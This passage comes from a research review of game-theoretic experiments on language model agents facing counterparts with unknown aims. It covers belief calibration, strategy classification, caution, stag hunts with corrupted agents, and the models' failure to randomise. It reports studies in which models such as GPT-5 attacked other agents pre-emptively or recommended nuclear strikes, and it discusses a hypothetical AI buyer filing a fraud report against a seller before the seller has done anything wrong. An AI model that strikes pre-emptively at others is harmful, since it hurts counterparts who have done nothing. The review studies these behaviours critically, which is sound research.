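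| Payoff sensitivity | Does play stay the same when all payoffs change scale? | In Kuhn poker, yes for OLMo and Mistral, no for Qwen |
| Calibration | Are stated beliefs more accurate than equal odds? | Yes in 30 of 41 usable match-ups |
| Sequential rationality | Is play sound in positions that good players rarely reach? | Closer to the reference than random play in 3 of 9 cases, further in 3 |
| Belief and action | Is the stated belief right, and does the action fit it? | Beliefs far off; actions fit them somewhat more often than chance |
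| Value of information | Does the agent seek useful information? | Dark Hex only; Mistral barely beat random choice |

The randomisation score measures how much an action loses, because a model at temperature 0 can't randomise between actions. The adaptivity score failed a check by its designers, who ran a program built to learn from its opponent. Against the always-betting player in Kuhn poker, the program's winnings rose from 0.14 a hand in the first hundred hands to 0.34 afterwards, but it scored close to zero on adaptivity. The score compares the first thousand hands with the next thousand, and the program had learned nearly everything before the second thousand began. A language model could have adapted just as quickly and also scored close to zero.

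The stated beliefs were 0.250 (Qwen), 0.283 (OLMo) and 0.288 (Mistral) away from the equilibrium posterior. Giving every possibility equal odds would have produced a distance of 0.342 to 0.353. Starting each hand with the correct belief and never changing it would have produced a distance of 0.167 to 0.180, smaller than any of the models'. This comparison favours the fixed belief, which is correct by construction at the player's first decision. At later decisions, the models' beliefs were 0.420 to 0.428 from the posterior and the fixed belief was 0.417 to 0.491 from it, so the models' beliefs were about as accurate as if they had learned nothing from the opponent's moves.

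The models put 0.390 to 0.528 of their action probability on a best response to their stated belief, compared with 0.361 to 0.376 for a random choice. Qwen did best. In match-ups where the action mostly responded to what the model could see, Qwen beat chance by 0.19 and Mistral by 0.17, while OLMo fell 0.04 short of it. A mismatch between belief and action doesn't prove that a model is confused, because the models were told to assume an unexploitable opponent when stating a belief but were given no type of opponent when choosing an action. A cautious action would also count as inconsistent, because a best response maximises the average payoff. For example, Ann might fold her queen at even odds because she would rather lose 1 for certain than risk losing 2.

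The study also gives direct evidence of habit. In 10 of the 38 match-ups where good play varied with the situation, the model always made the same choice. In Leduc poker, Mistral took the same action in every comparable position. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.2 removed most of this rigidity. Across all the match-ups that allowed a test, the number with a constant action fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50, and OLMo went from never varying its play in Kuhn poker to always varying it. The belief results hardly changed. A researcher who tested only at temperature 0 could therefore have mistaken an effect of that setting for a trait of the model.

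These results come from three small, non-reasoning models, each tested with one prompt format. They also depend on a single reference equilibrium. Against an opponent that always bets, a bet reveals nothing, so Ann would be right to stay at even odds and call, but her belief would still be scored as 0.25 off. Departing from the reference also often loses little value. The chosen action was within 0.01 of the best available value in 80% of Kuhn poker decisions and 87% of Leduc decisions, but only 51% of Goofspiel decisions. A stated belief is also only a verbal report, and beliefs that researchers read from a model's internal states can be more accurate.

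The only hidden thing in these games was private information. An experimenter could score beliefs about hidden objectives in the same way by deciding how many sellers are friendly and scripting how each type behaves. In the earlier example, where the correct belief after one gesture was 0.75, a buyer that stated 0.6 would be off by 0.15. But if the experimenter gave the buyer the types and their odds, the test would cover only the easier part of the buyer's job, which is updating its belief based on the seller's behavior.

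### Fitting noise and depth of reasoning

Another approach is to assume that agents make mistakes and to estimate how many. *Quantal response* models, developed by the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, assume that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. An agent chooses action *a*, whose expected payoff is *U*(*a*), with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda U(b)}}$$

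The number λ measures precision. The agent picks at random when λ = 0 and gets closer to always playing a best response as λ grows. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that the seller is friendly with probability 0.75, so Share is worth 3 and Guard is worth 2. It chooses Share 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs also reflect the other players' mistakes.

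Hidden objectives make λ hard to estimate. A buyer that Shares 73% of the time might have λ = 1 and a belief of 0.75, or λ = 5 and a belief of 0.55, because the formula gives the same probability for both. An experimenter who doesn't know what the buyer believes can't tell a buyer that trusts the seller but whose choices are more random from a more precise one that is nearly undecided.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, used a *truncated* version that adds depth of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and players at each higher level respond to the levels below. The share of players at level *k*, and their precision, are

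$$f_k = \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!}, \qquad \lambda_k = \gamma k$$

where τ is the average level and γ adjusts for how strongly the particular game's payoffs affect choices. At τ = 1, 37% of choices come from level 0, another 37% from level 1 and 18% from level 2. Jia and colleagues had 22 models play 13 games 30 times each, and estimated τ separately for each model and game. The reasoning models GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the top score in the most games. All 22 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times over, so the ranking says little about current systems.

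The scores are also easy to misread because what counts as deep reasoning depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a random opponent earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so every level above 0 leans towards defection, and a high τ means that the model defected a lot. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 did well in such games because it was good at securing mutual benefits, which is close to the opposite of what the score measures. GPT-o1, one of the strongest models elsewhere, scored only 0.143 in the standard dilemma. This score doesn't show whether it chose at random or cooperated, because the fitted model can't represent a player that cooperates more than half the time.

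Caution causes the same confusion. In one of the stag hunts, two hunters who go for the stag get 20 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare is worth 7 if the other player hunts the stag and 5 otherwise. Players at every level above 0 prefer the stag. An agent that always took the hare for its guaranteed 5 would therefore get a τ near zero, as would an agent that chose at random.

Two of the 13 games were tests of incomplete information in which the players faced one of two payoff tables, with odds of 50:50 or 90:10. These are the payoffs for the player choosing a row:

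| | Table 1, other picks left | Table 1, other picks right | Table 2, other picks left | Table 2, other picks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 10 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Bottom row | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The top row is better in every column, so the player needs no belief about which table applies or what the other player will do. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 4.225 at both even and 90:10 odds, close to the highest scores in the study. Recognizing that one row is always better is a useful skill, but it requires no inference about the other player. LLaMA-3.1-405B scored 1.658 at even odds and 0.226 at 90:10. A wrong belief about the type can't explain these low scores, because no belief would have made the bottom row better.

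Another game gave one player the true payoffs and the other a false table, with a warning that it was false. Jia and colleagues describe it as a signalling game, in which the informed player sends a signal to influence the other. But in the prompts they print, each player only chooses a row or a column, and there is no message to send or interpret. The uninformed player doesn't even know its own payoffs. The game tests how a model handles unreliable information, but gives it no evidence from which to infer what the other player wants.

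### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that have trained together can look skilled because they are used to one another. Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), checks for this by placing them with unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 test scenarios covering social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and the division of tasks. The unfamiliar agents were also trained by reinforcement learning, which saved much of the work of designing scenarios by hand. The tests revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that performance during training had not shown.

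*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the protocol in more detail. The agents under test can train in the environment without limit, but not with the *background population*, the unfamiliar agents they will face in the test. During the test they get no further training, and they usually play alongside some familiar partners too. Because they already know the environment, poor performance points to trouble with agents whose policies they don't know.

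A low score doesn't show why the agent did badly, though. It may misjudge what a stranger wants, or understand the stranger's aims and still fail to predict its moves. To separate the two, an experimenter could use pairs of strangers that behave identically at first but have opposite aims, like the friendly and hostile sellers' agents that open with the same polite question. The tested agent can't be faulted for treating both alike until their behaviour differs, so the useful measures are how much it has risked by then and how quickly it responds.

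*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) examines generalisation in language model agents. Contestants entered agents to be tested in Concordia, software that simulates social situations in text. In a mixed-motive scenario the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as a buyer's and a seller's do. This is closer to the purchasing agent's situation than poker is. But nobody can compute the correct belief or the best reply in an open-ended conversation, so the scores have to be based on outcomes. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether an agent succeeded by reading its partner well or by being agreeable to everyone.

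### Naming the strategy

Some researchers try to identify the rule behind an agent's choices. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, using FAIRGAME, a program that runs language models through repeated games and logs their moves. They trained several classifiers on artificial records of four well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. With random errors in 5% of moves, the best classifier identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time.

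Researchers applied a strategy classifier to games between older language models, keeping only the cases in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. Llama 3.1 405B was classified as playing win-stay, lose-shift in 46.5% of these cases, the largest share of any strategy for any model. GPT-4o had the smallest share of constant defection, at 10.2%. Mistral Large did not clearly favour any strategy, with shares between 19.7% and 29.9%.

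Ten rounds are often too few to separate the strategies. If both players cooperate throughout, then always cooperating, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift all produce the same record. Huynh and colleagues counted every label that fitted the moves. A model that met only cooperators and always cooperated could therefore appear to divide its play evenly among three strategies, so an apparently balanced mix may come from games that cannot distinguish them. The labels are also in doubt because the paper describes the numbers in its payoff table as payoffs, but the option it calls defection is the tempting one only if they are penalties.

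The classifier has the same weakness as a Bayesian agent with a short list of types, since it can choose only among four strategies. Discarding uncertain cases helps, but also removes the games in which a model may have been following some other rule.

Huynh and colleagues classify policies, the rules that map past moves to the next one. They call such a rule a "behavioural intention", but acknowledge that the models' behaviour doesn't reflect genuine intentions. Knowing an agent's policy doesn't reveal its motive. A generous agent might play tit for tat, but so might a selfish one that cooperates only to keep the other player cooperating. If both players know when the game will end, the last round can help tell the two apart, because the selfish agent then has nothing left to gain by cooperating.

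## Do language model agents play safe?

An agent that fears a stranger can protect itself in two ways. It can withdraw by choosing an option whose payoff doesn't depend on the stranger, as the purchasing agent does when it Guards. Or it can pre-empt by acting against the stranger first. For example, if a buyer could get a seller's agent suspended from the marketplace by reporting it for fraud, a pre-emptive buyer would file the report before the seller had done anything wrong.

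Both responses can come from the same fear, but pre-emption gives the counterpart a reason to be afraid too. If sellers can also report buyers, a friendly seller that expects a nervous buyer to report it may report the buyer first, only to protect itself, whereas a buyer that pays the list price threatens nobody. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), a theoretical model of agents that can destroy one another, sorts an agent's possible actions into three kinds: striking the other agent, collaborating with it, and doing neither. An experiment would need to offer all three to show which kind of caution an agent prefers, but the main experiments on language models offer only two.

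### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each agent either attacked or did nothing. The agents chose simultaneously, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without assigning them numbers. From best to worst, they were attacking while the other agent did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents were told only that the number of periods was unknown. From the second period on, each agent saw its own past choices and reasoning.

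Three variations each changed one thing. One added a third agent, another told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and the last let them post non-binding public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games per version, for a total of 80 games per version and 320 overall.

At least one agent attacked in 65% of the baseline games, an outcome Chupilkin calls war. The rate was 81.3% with three agents, 100% when agents knew when the game would end, and 42.5% when they could exchange messages. The rates for each model below are calculated from the averages and differences he reports, and the last row from his counts of attackers.

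| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, games ending in war | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini, games ending in war | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, games ending in war | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet, games ending in war | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of all agents that attacked | 49% | 62% | 83% | 26% |

One attacker is enough to start a war, so the war rate makes the agents look more aggressive than they were. About half of them attacked in the baseline. For the same reason, adding a third agent makes war more likely even if the agents don't change their behavior. If each agent had attacked independently and as often as in the two-agent game, the war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The actual rate was ten points higher, which suggests that the agents also became more willing to attack, especially Sonnet.

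Most wars began before the agents had learned anything about each other. In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first period. When the agents knew that the tenth period would be the last, 60 of 80 did, and only one pair of agents kept the peace until the tenth. In its logs, Gemini reasoned backwards from the last period, where attacking is clearly better, and concluded that it should attack at once.

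The timing also casts doubt on Chupilkin's explanation that messages reduced wars by letting agents reassure each other. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was posted, so they had none to read in the first period. Yet first-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages, which accounts for the whole difference between the two versions. Telling the agents that they could communicate therefore seems to have mattered more than the messages themselves. The messages varied by model. Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round ahead, but nearly half of GPT-5's messages argued openly for attacking.

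### Fear or greed

The agents had to give a private reason for each choice, and some sound like textbook caution. GPT-5 wrote in one baseline game that "the maximin, risk-dominant choice in period 1 is to ATTACK". Under the same rules, Sonnet chose to do nothing so that it could signal cooperation and see whether the other agent would reciprocate.

Chupilkin sorted the reasons by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 27.9% were about precaution or pre-emption and 50.8% were about testing cooperation when the end is unknown. With three agents, precaution rose to 34.4% and testing cooperation fell to 41.1%. Reasoning backwards from the end rose from 1.2% in the baseline to 27.3% when the agents knew the end. Trust and signalling rose from 5.1% to 14.0% when they could send messages.

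These shares are a poor guide to why agents attacked. Each agent gave one reason per period, so the 28 peaceful baseline games would have produced 560 reasons and the 52 wars only 106. About 186 reasons (27.9%) were precautionary, so at least 80 of those came from games in which nobody attacked. The sorting also had no category for greed, although Chupilkin notes that some attackers wrote about exploiting the other side. He cautions that the models wrote the logs under instruction, and that the logs may not show the real reasons for their choices.

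The agents' choices also can't show whether fear or greed led them to attack, because the outcomes are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, where both favour attacking. GPT-5 gave both reasons in one sentence in a three-agent game. Chupilkin didn't run a version in which peace ranks above a successful surprise attack, where fear would have been the only reason to attack.

The prompt also doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. Suppose the game lasts ten periods and uses the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). If only the final outcome counts, both motives favour attacking. If payoffs add up, attacking a peaceful agent immediately earns 5, while ten periods of peace earn 30. Assuming that peace lasts once it has survived the first period, an agent maximising its average payoff should hold back unless it is more than 96% sure that the other will attack immediately.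 A maximin agent should still attack, because that guarantees it at least 1 instead of 0. GPT-5's attacks would look like real fearfulness if payoffs add up, but like ordinary self-interest if only the final outcome counts. Sonnet's logs compare a stream of good outcomes with a single best one, so it took payoffs to add up. Some of the gap between the models may come from how they interpreted the rules.

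Agents in this game could not withdraw. Doing nothing left them exposed to the worst outcome, and attacking was their only protection. A high attack rate therefore doesn't mean the same model would strike first if it could take shelter. The experiment also tests how agents act when they don't know what the other side will do. The prompt ranks outcomes only for the agent reading it, but it presents the game as the same for everyone, so the agents had little reason to wonder what the other side wanted.

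Other strike experiments treat the motive for attacking differently. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a side called Alpha, which can win at once by launching a nuclear weapon. Its opponent, Beta, can't retaliate, so a launch can't be an attempt to avoid being hit first. The experiment varies how badly Alpha needs to launch. At one extreme Alpha holds 10% of the resources and Beta holds 55%, and at the other the shares are reversed. Fear of losing could explain a launch when Alpha is behind but hardly when it is ahead, though the prompt also tells the model that its leadership expects a win. In a first-strike scenario in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the prompt gives the model a reason to be afraid. It reports that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and warns that hesitation means annihilation. A model that strikes there is responding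 to a stated threat, which is quite different from facing an opponent whose aims are unknown.

### When the safe choice isn't the selfish one

The stag hunt separates the two motives better. A greedy hunter wants the stag if enough others join in, and only a hunter who doubts the others has a reason to choose a hare. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used the payoffs from the earlier example, where a hunter gets 4 from a successful stag hunt, 0 from a failed one and 2 from a hare regardless of what the others do.

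Groups of two, three or five agents, all running the same model, played for up to four rounds. The main setting had five agents, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose the stag. The agents announced their choices in a fixed order, each with a one-sentence justification, and could read all earlier announcements. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

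The simulator corrupted some of the agents by reversing every choice they made between stag and hare. It announced and carried out the reversed choice, and had the same model write a justification for it. The honest agents didn't know which agents were corrupted or how many there were.

With one agent in five corrupted, at least three of the five chose the stag in 97% of rounds before any choices were switched. With four in five corrupted, they still did so in 78%. After the switching, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent and 12% with four. The switching itself therefore caused most of the drop in success, and the agents moved to the hare only slowly.

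Honest agents retreated to the hare too slowly. They would have earned 2 per round by always taking it, but they averaged 1.70 with three agents corrupted and 1.44 with four. The payoffs and success rates that Liu and colleagues report for four corrupted agents are consistent only if honest agents still chose the stag about half the time, which a maximin player would never have done. The switching made it harder to learn to avoid the stag, because whenever a corrupted agent retreated to the hare, the others read that it had gone for the stag.

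The caution that the agents did show depended on the announcements they had read. An agent that had seen only stag announcements was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than one that had seen only hare announcements. In the main setting, the stag is worth the risk if each of the others hunts it with a probability of at least 39%. Liu and colleagues compared the honest agents' choices in all settings with a simple rule, under which an agent takes the share of stag announcements so far as this probability and hunts the stag if it is high enough. The rule matched 83% of the choices overall, but only 62% of Llama's. This agreement doesn't prove that the models made such a calculation.

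The prompt probably made the agents more trusting. It gave them the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, though it also told them to consider whether they trusted the others. The study had no five-agent game without corruption for comparison. In two-agent games without corruption, five of the seven models averaged exactly 4, so they always chose the stag, but some of those games needed only one hunter and involved no risk. Liu and colleagues state that the uncertainty in their game is about what others will do, so even the agents that retreated weren't guarding against hostile aims.

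In older models, apparent caution could be an effect of the order in which the prompt listed the options. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) varied the order of options A and B in a stag hunt. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, it picked A in 25% of runs if A came first and in 74% if B came first. In one pair of answers, a model called B the safer choice both times, although B was the hare in one version and the stag in the other. Chupilkin's baseline prompt lists attacking first, and in his robustness checks, he reanalysed the same games without changing the wording. A preference for the first option could have raised his attack rates, but it wouldn't explain why they varied so much between versions of his game.

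### Unknown odds

Caution towards strangers might be part of a more general dislike of missing information. Economists call a decision risky if the odds are known and ambiguous if they are only partly known. Daniel Ellsberg documented in 1961 that people often avoid ambiguous options, and *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) lists several theories that try to explain this. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one of them, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. In their theory, the agent judges each option by the worst odds it considers possible, as in the distributionally robust models described earlier.

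In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized open language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families a choice like Ellsberg's. In one prompt, the first urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, the second holds 50 balls in an unspecified mix, and drawing a red ball from either pays $30. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order of the options, which at first made it seem indifferent. Qwen3-8B was erratic.

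When the prompt stated the odds, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning switched on, took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. The same model avoided the urn with unstated odds, so it doesn't avoid gambling in general.

It is harder to tell how strongly the models dislike ambiguity. If red and black are equally likely in the second urn, both urns are worth $15 on average, so even a very slight preference for known odds would produce the same choice every time. An experimenter could measure the strength of this preference by removing red balls from the known urn until the model switches. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility and thinks any mix is possible would stay with the known urn even if it held only one red ball. Since only red paid, a model that suspected the second urn held few red balls would also have avoided it,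 even if it didn't dislike ambiguity.

The purchasing agent's choice has the same form, since Share's odds are unknown and Guard's payoff is certain. But the mix of balls in an urn has no reasons behind it and doesn't react to the person drawing. A hunter can work out that the other hunter would also like a stag, which is some evidence about what it will do. The other hunter also adapts to what the first one does, so if the first keeps taking hares, the second will soon do the same, and the first hunter's caution will look justified. Another agent can also give someone a reason to strike first, which an urn cannot.

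No published experiment seems to have tested the same models with both an urn and an unknown counterpart. Tak and colleagues leave bargaining and repeated interaction to future work. Their study shares only one model family with Liu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1, which wasn't among the exceptions in the urn test. In the stag hunt, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 3.56 in the two-agent games without corruption, so it must have hunted a stag successfully in at least 78% of its turns. It didn't treat an unknown partner like an unknown urn, but the instruction to coordinate and the games that needed only one hunter could explain the difference.

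### Hidden payoffs

Experiments that hide what the counterpart wants and then check for maximin choices are very hard to find. Jia and colleagues' two games of incomplete information can't show whether a model is playing safe, because one row was better whichever payoff table applied, so a cautious player would pick the same row as one simply maximizing its payoff. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) comes closer. In one group of its games, a model plays repeatedly against a fixed opponent and has to use the opponent's moves to infer a hidden property, which in some experiments is the opponent's type. But the paper uses "incomplete information" broadly, to include uncertainty about how the opponent behaves, and it mainly tests whether models draw the right inference and act on it, rather than how they protect themselves before they have anything to infer from.

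The purchasing agent's game could test this directly. The experimenter would hide the seller's payoffs and gradually raise what the buyer earns by choosing Share with a friendly seller, while keeping Guard at 2 and Share with a hostile seller at 0. A buyer that thinks half the sellers are friendly switches to Share once it can earn more than 4. A buyer that still chooses Guard when it could earn 40 from Share is either acting as if fewer than one in twenty sellers were friendly or following maximin, in which case it would never switch.

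*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two stag hunts that work on a similar principle, with known payoffs. In the standard version, hunting the stag pays 4 if the other player does too and 0 if not, while hunting the hare pays 3 if the other player hunts the stag and 2 if not. The stag is the better choice if the probability that the other player hunts it is above two thirds. In the riskier version, the same outcomes pay 5, 0, 4 and 3, which raises the threshold to three quarters. A model that hunts the stag in the first version and the hare in the second is taking into account how likely the other player is to cooperate. A model that hunts the hare in both could be following maximin or just be pessimistic about the other player.

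Running the buyer's test twice, once with the seller's payoffs shown and once with them hidden, would show how much of the buyer's caution comes from not knowing the seller's aims. The prompt must not specify the buyer's attitude to risk, unlike the stag hunt prompt in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025), which described the model as risk-averse. If the buyer could also report the seller for fraud, the test would show whether it prefers to withdraw or to act against the seller first.

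## Can language model agents randomise?

An agent can protect itself against a counterpart it doesn't know by randomising as well as by being cautious. Suppose the purchasing agent can check only one delivery in ten for missing parts. If it picks deliveries at random, a supplier that ships too little always runs a 10% risk of being caught. If it inspects every tenth delivery instead, the supplier can count deliveries and ship too little only when no inspection is due.

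To protect itself this way, an agent must choose suitable probabilities and then act on them, and it can fail at either step. It might decide to inspect one time in ten but never inspect, or it might randomise correctly but with the wrong probabilities. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two steps separately, using a game in which models had to work out the probabilities themselves and a task that stated them.

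### A game with one growing prize

The game is a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tried on people in 2001. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. The payoffs are multiples of a base prize:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
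|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row *k*, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

Foster set *k* to 2, 4 or 8, which changes only Row's prize for matching on Top. In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other gains nothing by favouring one action. Row plays Top with probability *t*, and Column plays Left with probability *l*. Left and Right are equally good for Column when *t* satisfies the left-hand equation below, and Top and Bottom are equally good for Row when *l* satisfies the right-hand equation.

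$$t + 2(1-t) = 2t + (1-t) \;\Rightarrow\; t = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad kl + (1-l) = l + 2(1-l) \;\Rightarrow\; l = \tfrac{1}{k}$$

Row's own prize doesn't affect how Row should mix its choices. When the prize rises from 2 to 8, Row should still choose Top half the time, and Column should cut its use of Left from one half to one eighth. A Row player that simply goes after the bigger prize will choose Top more than half the time.

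A cautious Row player would choose Top less often as the prize *k* grows. When *k* is above 2, the game isn't zero-sum, and Row's equilibrium mix is no longer its maximin strategy. At *k* = 8, the equilibrium mix of a fair coin averages only 1.5 for Row if Column always plays Right. Playing Top one time in eight averages 1.875 whatever Column does, while playing Top every time guarantees only 1. Neither equilibrium reasoning nor caution would therefore explain an agent choosing Top more as the prize grows.

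Three of the six models have open weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings for every outcome. It therefore gave the models information about what the other player wanted, but not about how it would choose. The prompt didn't mention randomising or tell the models to maximise their earnings.

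Language models often favour a particular letter or whichever option comes first, so Foster wrote 12 variants of each prompt, using three pairs of letters as names for the actions, assigning the letters both ways round, and listing the actions in both orders. Each decision began a new conversation. Pooling the replies across base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000 gives 1,440 per role and value of *k* for each open model and 360 for each commercial one.

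### Why the models chose one action

With reasoning switched on, all six models chose according to their own prize. At *k* = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% rate among people in the original experiment. At *k* = 4, five of the models already chose Top in more than 97% of replies, while Gemini did so in 64%.

The Column results look closer to equilibrium for some models. Equilibrium requires choosing Left 25% of the time at *k* = 4 and 12.5% at *k* = 8. Gemma chose it in 16% and 15% of replies, and Haiku in 19% and 17%. Qwen almost never chose Left at these values, and Gemini never did. Luna's rate fell but remained too high, at 34% and 23%. Nemotron's rate stayed at 47% and was unrelated to the payoffs, because it picked the first-listed action in 95.5% of its Column replies.

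At *k* = 2, the same habit produced averages close to equilibrium. Gemma, playing Row, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so in at least 96% of theirs. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the pooled shares were at or close to the 50% that equilibrium requires. But an opponent that knew the order of the options could have predicted nearly every choice.

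Foster also read 68 randomly sampled replies from the games with larger prizes. In all 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, with mistakes in a few of Haiku's, and then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. When Haiku played Column, it justified Right by its larger equilibrium probability, and Left on the grounds that both actions earned the same on average and Left gave a better joint result. Haiku's share of Left therefore came from two arguments that each led to a definite answer, although its choice would still have been hard to predict for an opponent that couldn't foresee which argument Haiku would use.

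If the opponent plays its equilibrium mix, both actions earn the same on average, so an agent loses nothing in a single game by picking one instead of randomising. Picking one becomes a problem when many copies of a model receive the same prompt and choose the same action for the same reason. At *k* = 8, two copies of the same model playing Row chose the same action in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 50% for two players tossing fair coins. A company that learned how one buyer's agent behaves could use that knowledge against every other buyer with the same model and a similar prompt.

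In three of the six sampled replies as Row, Gemma reasoned about safety and chose Top because both actions had the same minimum payoff and Top had the larger maximum. That comparison is correct for single actions, but it leaves out mixtures, which can guarantee almost twice as much at *k* = 8.

The resemblance to people is harder to interpret. At the $100 prize, 42% of Gemini's Row replies at *k* = 4 and 27% at *k* = 8 named Goeree or Holt, so Gemini sometimes recognised the experiment. The other five models almost never named them, and their choices also followed their own prize. People also vary in how well they play such games. Foster cites studies in which professional tennis players and football penalty takers came closer to the equilibrium mix than laboratory subjects did.

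### Following stated probabilities

The second task removed the opponent and the prizes. The model's instructions were to choose a named letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The task used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%. The model only had to follow the instructions, so a failure can't be due to choosing the wrong strategy.

With reasoning on and no tool, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so in every reply where the two probabilities differed. Luna made 6 exceptions in 960 replies and Nemotron 46 in 3,840. When Foster asked for a letter to be chosen one time in ten, five of the six models never chose it.

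The average error, between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points, understates the problem. A program that always picks the likelier letter is only 1 point off when the stated probability is 1% or 99%, and 10 points off at 10% or 90%. Its error over the nine values averages 15.4 points, assuming it splits its choices evenly at 50%. Gemini's average error of 15.5 points was therefore almost exactly that of a program that never randomises between unequal options.

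In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found the same behaviour in older models. They asked for a "1" with a given probability and a "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests at each probability. All eight models jumped from almost no 1s to almost all 1s near 50%, rather than producing more 1s in step with the requested probability. Even a request for 49% produced almost only 0s. When the requested odds were equal, some models strongly preferred certain words, such as "sun" over "moon", but a one-point difference in the odds overrode this preference.

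Raising the temperature did little. Gemini 2.5 Pro still jumped at 50% on its highest setting. In Foster's game, a higher temperature made the open models' answers without reasoning more varied, but it pushed them towards one half even where equilibrium required a different probability. Gemma's share of Left at *k* = 8 rose from 28% to 32% at higher temperatures, further from the correct 12.5%. The variation that temperature adds is not tied to the probabilities in the prompt.

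Reasoning could also make the problem worse. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 points with immediate answers to 18.4 with reasoning. A keyword search found the imagined result of a random draw, such as a coin landing on one side, in 82% of Nemotron's reasoning replies and 65% of Gemma's. But Gemma never chose the less likely letter, so its imagined draws can't have been random.

Language models can evidently work out the right probabilities and still fail to randomise accordingly. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which the best policy was to assign a fragment to gene A 40% of the time. All five worked out the 40% but then almost always answered B. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the same problem with simulated survey answers and connects it to instruction tuning, which may be a cause.

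A different prompt may help models randomise. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that has the model write a random-looking string and then apply a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. For example, the model might add up the characters and choose A if the total is even. The paper reports that the most capable models came close to the requested probabilities this way, with no outside tool. The failures above occurred under ordinary prompts, so they may not reflect a fixed limit on what a model can do.

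### Patterns in repeated play

A model that sees its earlier choices could try to correct its bias. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with the same stated probabilities, showing it what it had already chosen. At 50%, five of the six models moved to a roughly even split, with shares between 49% and 55%. They did this by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. If they did this in ordinary matching pennies, an opponent that always expected a switch would win 80% to 99% of rounds.

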